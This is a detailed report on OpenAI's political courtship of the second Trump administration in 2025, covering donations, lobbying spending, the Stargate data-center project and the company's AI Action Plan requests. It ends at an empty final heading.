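# OpenAI's courting of the second Trump administration in 2025

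## Why did OpenAI need to win Trump over, and how did it gain access?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman and Elon Musk started it in 2015 with several researchers, as a nonprofit laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software as capable as people at most tasks. Musk left in 2018 and Altman took over. Chris Lehane, a former aide in Bill Clinton's White House, runs global affairs, which handles the company's dealings with governments. In 2025 OpenAI built a working relationship with Donald Trump's second administration, though Altman had once called Trump a threat to America. Filings and signed statements document part of how that happened. The rest comes from news reports that rely on anonymous sources, and on at least one point a filing is hard to reconcile with what those sources said.

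### What the company needed from Washington

OpenAI would have needed the government's help whoever won the 2024 election. Large AI models are trained and run in data centers full of specialized chips, and the company's plans for these centers had become too large for a private firm to carry out alone. A campus it joined in Abu Dhabi in 2025 has a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Building on anything like that scale in the United States requires new power supply, permits and environmental reviews, and projects abroad need American export licenses because the US government controls where the best chips may go.

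OpenAI also needed outside money to build data centers. Altman brought the company's board a plan for a vast build-out, already named Stargate, in 2023, and he asked Microsoft to invest more than $100 billion. Microsoft balked after the board removed Altman for five days that year, according to a February 2025 Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek outlet To Vima. Altman found partners in the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank and the software company Oracle. He had also spent years looking for investors in the Gulf, where American chip policy could block a deal.

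AI companies also wanted Washington to take a relaxed view of copyright, because they train their models on text and images that other people own. They wanted relief from state AI laws as well. Legis1, a site that follows lobbying, listed both among OpenAI's interests in Washington in 2025, along with federal support for data centers.

### Altman's politics before the election

Altman was poorly placed to ask Trump for any of this. In 2016 he endorsed Hillary Clinton and wrote on his blog that Trump was "an unprecedented threat to America" and "erratic, abusive and prone to fits of rage". In an earlier post that summer, he granted that Trump was "right about some big things", including slow economic growth, but wrote that anyone who knew the history of Germany in the 1930s would find him chilling to watch. He also called Trump "unfit to be President" on Twitter, according to Axios' *OpenAI's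 Altman responds to Dem letter demanding he explain Trump donation* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman now backs Donald Trump* gives a different version of the "threat" line, quoting him as calling Trump's principles "an unacceptable threat to America".

Sam Altman gave almost exclusively to Democrats, including $200,000 for Joe Biden's re-election campaign in 2023, according to a second Wall Street Journal report, from July 2025, that To Vima also carried. The Journal based the report on interviews with White House officials, technology executives, lobbyists and political donors, and attributed little of it to anyone by name.

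Those interviewees describe Altman as a loyal donor who was losing patience with Biden's policies. He thought the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, was laughably small at roughly $50 billion and spread its money too widely. Biden's limits on chip exports frustrated him more directly. The administration feared that China would get chips sold to third countries, and its restrictions held up the infrastructure Altman had spent years trying to build in the Middle East.

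By July 2025 Altman had an interest in making his change of heart look old and principled, so his anonymous friends' account of it deserves some suspicion. But what he published before the election supports the part about infrastructure. In a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, he argued that "infrastructure is destiny" in a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI, and in an essay that September he called for abundant computing power, "which requires lots of energy and chips". His complaint about Biden's policy follows from that position. The position also matches OpenAI's commercial needs, so we can't tell from it whether conviction or interest came first.

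### The 2024 outreach

OpenAI began courting Trump in the spring of 2024 in an effort aimed at both parties, according to the July report in To Vima. The company was expanding its Washington operation at the time. The newsletter article *AI Lobby Expands* reported that OpenAI had 35 global affairs staff that year, with 50 expected, and that its lobbyists included Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator.

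Altman and his colleagues saw Trump as a builder who loves winners, and they planned their approach to appeal to him. In June 2024 OpenAI executives met him in a Las Vegas hotel and showed him Sora, a then-unreleased system that generates video from written descriptions. Then they argued for government investment in AI infrastructure and for removing local rules and environmental reviews so that the United States could beat China.

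A couple of days later Trump told the podcaster Logan Paul that the country had to "take the lead over China" in AI, that the technology needed enormous amounts of electricity, and that "environmental impact people" were in the way. By the Republican convention in July, an AI build-out was part of his platform. The Journal concludes that the pitch worked. That may be right, since the podcast remarks closely match the pitch. But the evidence is mostly timing, and Trump had complained about environmental reviews long before he met anyone from OpenAI.

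OpenAI therefore turned toward Trump about half a year before his victory, initially as a hedge. Altman himself did so later, at least in public. He did not endorse or donate to either presidential candidate in 2024, and his friendly statements began only after the election. On November 6, the day after the vote, he posted about the importance of American leadership in AI, and in early December he said he looked forward to working with the new administration, as Fortune (2024) reported. In January 2025 he wrote on X that his view of Trump had changed.

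### Musk in the way

Trump's victory should have given OpenAI a willing partner, but it also gave great influence to Musk, the company's most determined opponent. Musk had left OpenAI after losing a struggle over its future. Its managers decided in 2017 that a nonprofit could never raise enough money, and in the talks about a for-profit structure Musk demanded majority control and the role of chief executive, according to emails in the court record. He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had broken an agreement to put the public good before profit. He withdrew the suit in June, refiled it in August and expanded it in November, and he asked a federal judge to stop OpenAI from becoming more fully for-profit. Altman replied that Musk resented having left before the company succeeded.

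By then Musk was Trump's biggest donor and rarely left his side. Altman publicly told a New York Times conference on December 4 that he was "not that worried" about Musk's influence, though he said he might be wrong, according to another Fortune (2024) story. But the people who spoke to the Journal for its February report in To Vima describe growing alarm. Musk's hatred of Altman was common knowledge at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and people close to Trump hesitated to pass on messages. Altman's advisers told him to meet Trump's allies elsewhere in Palm Beach to avoid running into Musk.

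Altman also tried indirect routes to Trump. In December OpenAI formed a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company whose co-founder Palmer Luckey is a prominent Trump supporter. Altman also asked 1789 Capital, an investment firm that Donald Trump Jr. had joined in November, to invest in OpenAI. The firm did not, and its spokesman declined to comment to the Journal.

One of the Palm Beach meetings was with Howard Lutnick, who was co-chairing the presidential transition and later became commerce secretary. The two accounts of it both come from unnamed people. In the February report, Altman told Lutnick that OpenAI would invest billions of dollars in American data centers and offered the project as a possible signature achievement for Trump. In the July report in To Vima, Lutnick yelled at Altman for being a leftist. Both could be true of the same conversation, but the yelling appears only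 in the later account, when OpenAI's standing was secure and the episode made a good opening to a comeback story.

The same July report says that OpenAI then realized it needed outside help and hired two men with standing in Trump's circle, the lobbyist and fundraiser Jeff Miller and the 2024 campaign adviser Chris LaCivita. Both made introductions. Miller Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2024) lists OpenAI as the client, with an effective date of November 11, 2024, six days after the election, although Miller didn't sign it until December 20. Trump announced Lutnick's nomination on November 19. If Lutnick was already the nominee when he lost his temper, as the July report says, then OpenAI had hired Miller before the quarrel and can't have hired him because of it.

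The registration covers energy, copyright, science and computing, but describes the work only as "general issues related to artificial intelligence research and deployment". Miller's colleague on the account, Jonathan Hiler, had directed legislative affairs for Vice President Mike Pence. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, put the fees at $680,000 by the end of 2025.

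Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, was probably more useful to OpenAI than either adviser. He had known Trump for years, and his company stood to gain from OpenAI's plans because OpenAI had taken over an Oracle data-center project in Texas after xAI pulled out. Ellison vouched for Altman, and four days before the inauguration he helped arrange a phone call with the president-elect. The call lasted 25 minutes, according to Kang and Metz in *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump*, a New York Times report that The Japan Times (2025) also ran. Three people familiar with the call told them that Altman promised AGI within Trump's term and said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build data centers. Trump asked about the construction, according to the February report. The call led to the Stargate announcement at the White House on January 21,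 2025, which surprised Musk.

Musk remained an obstacle for some months. In February he made an unsolicited $97.4 billion offer for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and the board rejected it. In May, according to the July report, he learned that Altman would appear with Trump in the Gulf to announce the Abu Dhabi campus, and he complained so insistently to Trump's aides and to G42, the local partner, that G42 canceled the event. The White House agreed to keep American officials away from it, and the announcement slipped by a week. Soon afterward Musk left the administration and fell out publicly with Trump over a tax and spending bill.

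### The million dollars

Altman's donation to Trump's inaugural fund, the private committee that pays for the events around a president's swearing-in, is the best-documented step in the courtship. People and companies may give to the fund without limit. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed on December 13, 2024 that Altman planned to give $1 million of his own money. "President Trump will lead our country into the age of AI," Altman said in a statement, adding that he was eager to support Trump's efforts to keep America ahead. The Associated Press reported, in a story ABC News ran as *OpenAI's Altman will donate $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund*, that technology companies and executives were working to improve their relations with the incoming administration. Meta had disclosed a gift of the same size a day earlier, and Amazon was planning one.

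Altman made the donation himself, but some outlets attributed it to OpenAI. Fortune's *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country’* (2024) ran the same AP text, with the words "personal donation" in its first sentence, under a headline that named OpenAI as the donor. The Trump Vance Inaugural Committee's *Report of Donations Accepted* (2025), as amended on July 31, lists Samuel Harris Altman as the donor of $1,000,000, received on December 13, the day of the announcement. It also lists corporate donations of $1,000,000 from Amazon and $50,000 from Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival.

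Still, the donor and the company were less separate than they appear in the donation record. OpenAI's press office confirmed the gift and later defended it, and the stated reason for it concerned national AI policy, which is OpenAI's business.

Altman's million-dollar donation to Trump's inaugural fund did little to make him stand out. The fund had raised a record $239 million by the April 2025 filing, more than double the total for Trump's first inauguration, and its hundreds of donors included Microsoft, McDonald's and JP Morgan Chase, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025). Altman got a ticket and watched from an overflow room, while Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai had places in the Capitol rotunda. Kang and Metz present this as a demotion. Altman told others that he wanted to avoid a public encounter with Musk, according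 to the Journal's February report. Seats were also short. Fortune (2025) reported that by early January fundraisers were telling prospective donors that certain events were full. Whichever explanation is right, the size of the gift didn't determine the seat, since Meta and Google had each given the same amount as Altman.

### The senators' letter

Three days before the inauguration, two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet, wrote to Altman and the heads of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Uber. In the letters, which the Office of Senator Warren (2025) published, they accused the donors of trying to "cozy up" to the new administration to escape scrutiny and limit regulation. As support, they listed the matters each company had pending before the federal government. OpenAI faced a Federal Trade Commission investigation into harm to consumers and a Securities and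 Exchange Commission investigation into whether it had misled investors. The senators asked five questions, with answers due by January 31.

Altman replied the same day in two posts on X (Washington Examiner, 2025). In the first he wrote, "funny, they never sent me one of these for contributing to democrats." In the second he said he was confused by the questions because "my company did not make a decision". His confusion was reasonable, because the senators acknowledged that the gift was personal but still asked him the same questions they had asked companies, about when "your company" decided and whether the board consented. The first post was a fair criticism of Democrats who had taken his money without complaint, but it didn't address the senators' argument, which was about a donor whose company was under federal investigation.

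Neither post addressed the most important question, whether anyone at OpenAI had discussed the donation with Trump's transition team or associates. Altman had spoken with Trump by phone the day before, but no account of that call mentions the donation. The senators had no evidence of a bargain and based their case on motive and timing.

### Lobbying bills and larger gifts

OpenAI's own spending in Washington, which did not include Altman's gift, was modest. Companies that lobby the federal government must report the cost every quarter. The first seven figures below come from Ithildin, an unofficial online dossier that compiles the filings, and the last comes from OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026).

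| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $340,000 | $560,000 |
| April–June | $480,000 | $620,000 |
| July–September | $430,000 | $920,000 |
| October–December | $510,000 | $890,000 |
| Full year | $1,760,000 | $2,990,000 |

The annual sums match those in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. OpenAI began lobbying in 2023, when it spent $260,000, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Altman's donation to the inaugural fund equaled more than half of what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI's lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House Office and the departments of Commerce and Labor.

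OpenAI's lobbying spending continued to grow, reaching $1 million in the first quarter of 2026. It rose to a record $1.2 million in the second, according to Quartz (2026). These amounts are still small for the industry. In the first quarter, Meta spent $7.1 million and Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models, spent $1.6 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

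In September 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna gave a much larger sum, $25 million, to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not give to candidates. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, attributes the gift to the couple jointly, while Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) credits Brockman alone. Nobody attributes it to OpenAI. The gift was about a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of the year and five times what OpenAI spent on lobbying from 2023 through 2025.

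The Brockmans gave another $25 million that fall to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives. Before these donations, Brockman's largest federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

When NOTUS asked about the money, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to a New Year's Eve post on X by Brockman. He wrote that he and his wife were donating to support pro-innovation policies and a "constructive dialogue" between officials and technology companies. He praised the administration's "willingness to engage directly with the AI community" and argued that the United States must work closely with builders and researchers if it wants AI to develop responsibly and the country to stay competitive.

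In *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor*, an article for The Verge, Field (2026) interpreted the Brockmans' gifts as part of a campaign against state regulation. Her best evidence is that the other super PAC, Leading the Future, bought advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-sponsored an AI safety bill. The case is more circumstantial for MAGA Inc. because the administration had taken the industry's side on state laws before the Brockmans gave anything. The gift could reward that position or help to keep it in place, but it can't have produced it.

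Tools for Humanity, a startup that Altman co-founded and chairs, gave $5 million to the same super PAC, MAGA Inc., according to the Revolving Door Project. Altman has meanwhile gone back to raising money for Democrats and plans to host an event for Senator Mark Warner of Virginia during the midterm season, according to The Information, which cited the New York Times.

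## What was announced at the White House on January 21, 2025, and what did each side gain?

Trump presented Stargate as a new American company that would invest at least $500 billion in AI data centers. The money was private, and work on the first site had begun while Joe Biden was president. Trump got to announce the investment on his first full day in office. OpenAI got his public support, even though Musk was working for him. By 2026 OpenAI had largely dropped the joint company that was supposed to build the data centers, which are still going up, but more slowly than planned.

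### The project before the announcement

The first Stargate site is in Abilene, in west Texas. Builders were clearing land there by the end of May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a database entry based on satellite images and company filings. About five months before the White House event, the site's developer, Crusoe, asked Texas for a permit to build a 360-megawatt gas power plant next to the data center. The state approved it in six days, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Crusoe began putting up the first two buildings in September 2024.

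The Stargate name was also older than the venture. Semafor's *Trump announces $500B AI investment alongside OpenAI, Softbank, and Oracle* (2025) noted on the day of the announcement that The Information had reported on OpenAI's earlier Stargate plan with Microsoft in March 2024.

Kang and Metz reported that the new version of Stargate had been in development for months, and that Altman and his partners timed the announcement so that Trump could take credit for it. Besides Ellison, Altman relied on Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, and Doug Burgum, the North Dakota governor whom Trump chose as interior secretary.

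It isn't clear how firm the deal was when Trump first heard about it. According to anonymous accounts, Altman told him on a call before the inauguration that it was complete. But Son said at the White House that the partners had signed only the day before, which was several days after the call. OpenAI's statement that afternoon also mentioned "definitive agreements" that it was still finalizing, though that phrase may refer only to later sites.

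Altman had reportedly promised on the call that AGI would arrive within Trump's term. He was more careful in public. At the White House he talked about AGI being built in America but gave no date, while Son said it was coming "very, very soon".

### In the Roosevelt Room

Video shows that the announcement took place in the Roosevelt Room, according to the American Presidency Project, an archive that republished the transcript of Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development* (2025). The archive corrected a note in the White House transcript that placed the event in the East Room. Some other accounts place it in the Oval Office.

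Trump spoke first, calling Stargate "the largest AI infrastructure project by far in history" and saying it would create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". Ellison, Son and Altman followed. Son was a little more careful with his figures than Trump, saying the partners would start deploying $100 billion at once, "with a goal of" reaching $500 billion within four years. He reminded Trump that he had promised $100 billion in December, and that Trump had told him to go for $200 billion.

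All three executives said they owed the project to Trump. "We wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President," Altman said. Son said they wouldn't have decided to go ahead if Trump had lost. Ellison said it would "simply be impossible" without him, and moments later mentioned that the first data centers were already under construction in Texas. He said ten buildings were in progress. That was an exaggeration, since Crusoe did not start on the third and fourth until March 2025, and the campus has eight.

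*Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement by OpenAI and SoftBank, sets out each company's role. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX would provide the initial equity. SoftBank would be responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. OpenAI would use the data centers. Oracle, Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia and Arm would supply technology.

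The companies did not say how much each would put in. Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *Trump staffers are reportedly ‘furious’ with Elon Musk*, wrote that OpenAI and SoftBank had reportedly committed $19 billion each. She also cited a report in The Information that Altman had told colleagues OpenAI would hold 40 percent. If the $19 billion figures are right, more than $60 billion of the first $100 billion still had to come from Oracle, MGX, lenders or other investors.

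### What the government contributed

Trump offered help with electricity and permits, but no federal money. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before, and he said he would use "emergency declarations" to let the companies generate power at their own sites. A week before leaving office, Biden had signed an order that opened federal land to data centers, as Just Security noted. When a reporter asked Trump whether he would rescind it, he said he would keep it.

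None of this was necessary for Abilene, which already had its land, its developer and a state permit for its gas plant. Later sites have also depended heavily on state and local decisions. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Texas approved a 2,582-megawatt gas plant for the Stargate campus in Shackelford County in November 2026. New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to the site in Doña Ana County in March 2026. Washington has some power over that project through the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which environmental groups are pressing to slow the project's permits.

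The best case for Altman's remark is that Trump's support made investors more willing to commit money. When OpenAI (2025) announced five more sites that September, it credited "President Trump's leadership" and his administration's policies with speeding up the work and attracting partners. But it did not name a policy, and Altman had been pursuing a similar build-out since 2023. Son's claim that the election decided the matter can't be checked. It may be true of the size of SoftBank's pledge, but it can't be true of the whole project.

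Trump gave up very little for the announcement. He called the investment a "declaration of confidence" in the country under a new president, and joked that the executives had said so, not him. Semafor noted that such announcements have a mixed record. In 2017 Trump promoted a $10 billion factory that the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn planned to build in Wisconsin, but the company has since largely abandoned the plan.

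OpenAI's main benefit was political. Trump introduced Altman by saying that, from everything he had read, Altman was "by far the leading expert" on AI. Trump had also personally endorsed the project, which gave his staff a reason to defend it, as they had to do almost immediately.

### The quarrel with Musk

Musk, who now led the new administration's cost-cutting effort, publicly attacked the president's announcement. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote on X in reply to a post by OpenAI. He added that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured" and that he had this "on good authority", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project* (2025).

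On January 22, Altman called Musk "the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time" in a post quoted by NBC DFW, a Texas television station. In a second post, he called Musk's claim about SoftBank "wrong, as you surely know" and invited him to visit the first site. He also wrote that what was great for the country was not always best for Musk's companies, and that he hoped Musk would mostly put the country first in his new role. Altman told OpenAI employees to "simply ignore" the criticism, according to a Washington Post report cited by Fortune (2025).

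Altman had reason to question Musk's motive, because Musk owned a competing AI company. But his answer about funding was weak. A construction site in Texas showed that the project was real, but it didn't show whether the partners could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of other sites.

The same day, Altman posted that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him" and that he wished he had done more of his own thinking. He wrote that he would not agree with Trump on everything but expected him to be "incredible for the country in many ways". In 2016, he had called Trump an "unprecedented threat". He did not say what Trump had done to change his mind. He wrote the post a day after Trump endorsed his project and during a fight with Trump's closest adviser, so he had an obvious reason to write it whether or not he meant it.

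Musk's posts angered some of the president's staff. An unnamed Republican close to the White House told Politico that they were "furious", and an unnamed Trump ally complained that the president had no leverage over Musk, as Nolan reported. When a reporter asked Trump whether the criticism bothered him, he said it did not. "He hates one of the people in the deal," Trump explained, apparently meaning Altman. This answer was useful to OpenAI because it treated a factual charge about financing as a personal grudge.

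### From a joint company to separate deals

The joint company was in trouble within months. The investor site Stocktwits reported that Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, said on a June 2025 earnings call that Stargate had not yet been formed. In July, according to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that SoftBank and OpenAI had not completed any data center deals and were now aiming for one small site in Ohio by the end of the year.

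The fullest account of what went wrong comes from The Information, which spoke to three people involved. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls* summarized its findings in February 2026. The joint company had not hired any staff and was not developing any data centers, because the partners could not agree on who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build data centers by itself, but lenders would not finance a company with heavy losses and an unproven business. So OpenAI went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each. All three companies declined to comment.

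The Oracle deal, the larger one, covers up to 4.5 gigawatts and is worth more than $300 billion over five years, by OpenAI's figures. In the SoftBank deal, OpenAI agreed to sign a long lease on a campus in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI controls the design, while SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, develops and owns the campus.

The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI now calls Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy". Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said the company deliberately works through partners to protect its balance sheet. That may be true of its current plans, but if The Information is right, OpenAI first tried to build on its own and failed.

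### What existed by late 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had committed in January 2025 to securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029 and had already passed that mark. But the January 2025 statement promised to invest $500 billion over four years and gave no figure in gigawatts. The 10 gigawatts are also capacity that OpenAI has signed contracts for, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explained, and most of it does not exist yet.

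Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey from the same month, counted seven American sites and found only Abilene running. The table starts from that survey. Later details come from Thomas and from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. Those for the two newest campuses come from Collins's *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (2026) and Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026).

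| Site | Planned gigawatts | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Six of eight buildings delivered (September 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Under construction; new gas plant permit (November 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Under construction, due late 2028 (September 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Under construction, nothing running (July 2026) |
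| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundation work (April 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundation work (April 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Some land cleared (April 2026) |
| Georgia | 3.2 | Planned (July 2026) |
| Former uranium plant, Ohio | 10 | 20-year lease signed; first 0.8 due in 2028 (August 2026) |

Oracle told investors in September 2026 that the six finished buildings in Abilene supply 618 megawatts. Oracle gave no date for the last two, but Epoch AI estimates, based on how long earlier buildings took, that they were running by November 1. That would bring the total to 824 megawatts for the computing equipment alone, or about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling and other uses. Even on this estimate, OpenAI has roughly a tenth of its 10 gigawatts running at Stargate's flagship site, nearly two years into a four-year plan.

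Crusoe finished the first two buildings at Abilene in a year, faster than any other project Cleanview has measured. Then power and cooling faults took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter, and the next two buildings missed their March 2026 date. That same month, a grid-powered campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana passed one gigawatt, about five times what Abilene had. On-site generation, which Trump had predicted would be "incredible", was slower and more expensive than grid power in this comparison.

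OpenAI's updates since January 2025 have mostly described commitments. In September 2025, it reported over $400 billion of planned investment over the following three years. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Abilene, the one finished campus, at $31.2 billion, including chips. That is less than a third of the $100 billion that the partners said they would begin deploying immediately, though spending at the other sites would add to the total.

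The more than 100,000 jobs Trump promised did not come "almost immediately" either. Thousands of people worked on the Abilene site in its first year. In September 2025, OpenAI was still forecasting some 25,000 onsite jobs at three new sites and a planned expansion in Abilene, plus tens of thousands elsewhere. It has since dropped the expansion. For the giant Ohio campus, it expects 35,000 construction jobs through 2032 but only 2,500 long-term ones.

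### Whether the money was there

Musk was largely right about the funding. His figure for SoftBank remains unconfirmed, but the partners did not have $500 billion, and the joint company apparently never spent its first $100 billion. The strongest evidence for his doubt is that lenders refused to back OpenAI, although this comes from anonymous sources.

Money has also been a problem abroad. OpenAI put a British Stargate project on hold in April 2026 and blamed regulation and energy costs. But Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Financial Times that the only thing that had changed was "the financing environment for OpenAI".

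The shortage of money did not stop construction in the United States, because other companies took on much of the cost and risk. Oracle owns the chips in Abilene. At the Ohio campus, SB Energy will own the buildings, and Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Deutscher cites, Nvidia would cover a loss of up to $105 billion if OpenAI withdraws and SB Energy has to sell the site. Nvidia expects to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips for that campus, so it is in effect lending its credit to a customer.

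## What did OpenAI ask of the AI Action Plan, and how did it receive the result?

Seven weeks after the Stargate announcement, OpenAI sent the White House a 15-page list of requests for the AI Action Plan. The administration was writing the plan as its main statement of AI policy and had asked the public for suggestions. The plan came out on July 23, 2025. OpenAI got much of what it wanted on permits and government use of AI, but no exemption from state laws and nothing on copyright. It praised the plan anyway, and a year later hired the White House adviser who had drafted it.

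### How the plan came about

Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, three days after taking office. He gave the job to his science adviser, his AI czar and his national security adviser, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60*. By July these were Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the investor David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was also secretary of state. OSTP invited comments and received more than 10,000, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025).

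Lehane (2025) signed OpenAI's submission, dated March 13. He put a sentence from Trump's January order at the top and quoted Vice President JD Vance in the first paragraph. He called the proposals "freedom-focused". They included a "freedom to innovate", meaning relief from state laws, and a "freedom to learn", meaning the right to train on copyrighted work.

Lehane also presented nearly every request as a way to beat China. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had impressed the industry that January, showed how narrow the American lead had become. He argued that state laws helped China because they are easier to enforce against American companies, and that copyright limits did too because Chinese developers would ignore them.

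### The five requests

OpenAI's first request was for protection from some state AI laws. Lehane cited a count of 781 AI bills introduced in state legislatures so far that year. He proposed that companies volunteer to work with the federal government on testing their models, perhaps through a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, would take an act of Congress, so OSTP could not have granted this request by itself.

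OpenAI wanted to loosen the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to American AI chips. Lehane proposed keeping the tiers but moving many more countries into the top one, with no cap on the computing power they could buy. The middle tier would hold only countries with a record of letting chips leak to China. China and its few allies would stay cut off. To protect American technology, the government could require data centers in top-tier countries to avoid Huawei chips and Chinese models that create security risks. Lehane described the plan in sales terms, dividing the world into a "total addressable market" and a "serviceable" one.

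The copyright request rested on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of protected work without the owner's consent. Lehane argued that training qualifies because models learn patterns from a work and do not replace it. He wrote that if Chinese developers could use any work for training and American developers could not, "the race for AI is effectively over." He asked the government to resist stricter foreign rules, such as the European Union's opt-out for rights holders, and to weigh in on American lawsuits that involved important principles. OpenAI was a defendant in several of those lawsuits.

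Lehane's infrastructure list was the longest. It included exemptions from federal environmental review, a law to speed up power lines and gas pipelines, and priority for data centers in the supply of turbines and transformers. He also supported tax credits, loans and other federal help with borrowing, along with government guarantees and "offtake", meaning that the government would commit to buying computing capacity. He called these ideas "solutions already proposed" by the administration.

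Finally, OpenAI wanted federal agencies to buy AI faster. Lehane wrote that a security approval called FedRAMP took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent. He suggested a quicker path for suppliers that met certain criteria, which could include having their own model in the top 20 on a recognized test. OpenAI would have met that criterion easily. He also asked the government to pay for custom models trained on classified data.

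### From licensing to voluntary testing

In May 2023, Altman had asked Congress for independent audits and an agency to license AI, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. Such an agency could have stopped a company from releasing a model. Under the 2025 proposal, participation would be voluntary, and companies that took part would gain protection from state laws.

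Lehane did not deny the change. He told Axios that the global conversation had shifted and that the biggest risk might now be missing the opportunity. He said companies like OpenAI had "gotten pretty comfortable" with how they were releasing the technology. That may explain why OpenAI worried less about its own products, but it is a poor argument against independent audits, which check whether a company is right to be comfortable. Lehane also said that state legislators wrongly treated AI like social media when it was more like electricity. That comparison does not support his argument much, because states regulate electricity closely.

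In *OpenAI #11*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz attacked both the proposals and their tone. He wrote that OpenAI wanted no AI regulation at any level of government and an exemption from all liability, and that its plan for getting them made no legal sense. This goes further than the submission, in which Lehane asked for "liability protections" and named only one kind, relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. But Lehane did not say what other protections he had in mind, so a reader who shared Mowshowitz's suspicions could reasonably fear that he wanted a full exemption.

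Mowshowitz also objected to the passages on DeepSeek, which he read as an attempt to ban a competitor. Lehane had warned that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data and that Beijing could force it to make its models harmful. Mowshowitz pointed out that DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so it can't alter downloaded copies or take data from the people who run them. He was right about copies already downloaded, but Lehane's warning still applies to DeepSeek's own app and to models it has yet to release.

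On copyright, Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's legal position defensible, though he would prefer a system of compulsory licenses that pays creators, as radio does. But he found the claim that the race would be over absurd. He argued that losing a share of its training data would make an American model somewhat worse, and that OpenAI knew this better than anyone. He also quoted Alexander Doria, who makes models trained only on open data. Doria pointed out that fair use depends partly on whether the new product harms the market for the old one, and that OpenAI had begun to sell research and creative-writing tools that compete with the writers whose work it had trained on.

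Mowshowitz liked several of the proposals for faster permits. He dismissed the tax incentives and credit support as a handout, arguing that private investors would gladly pay for data centers once the government removed the obstacles. That view was reasonable in March 2025, but OpenAI's later experience is evidence against it, if The Information is right that lenders refused to finance the company's data centers.

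Mowshowitz reported one good defense of the submission, from the writer John Pressman. Pressman argued that the administration had asked how America could stay ahead in AI, and OpenAI had answered in the same terms. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, writing that "when people tell you who they are, you should believe them."

### What the White House published

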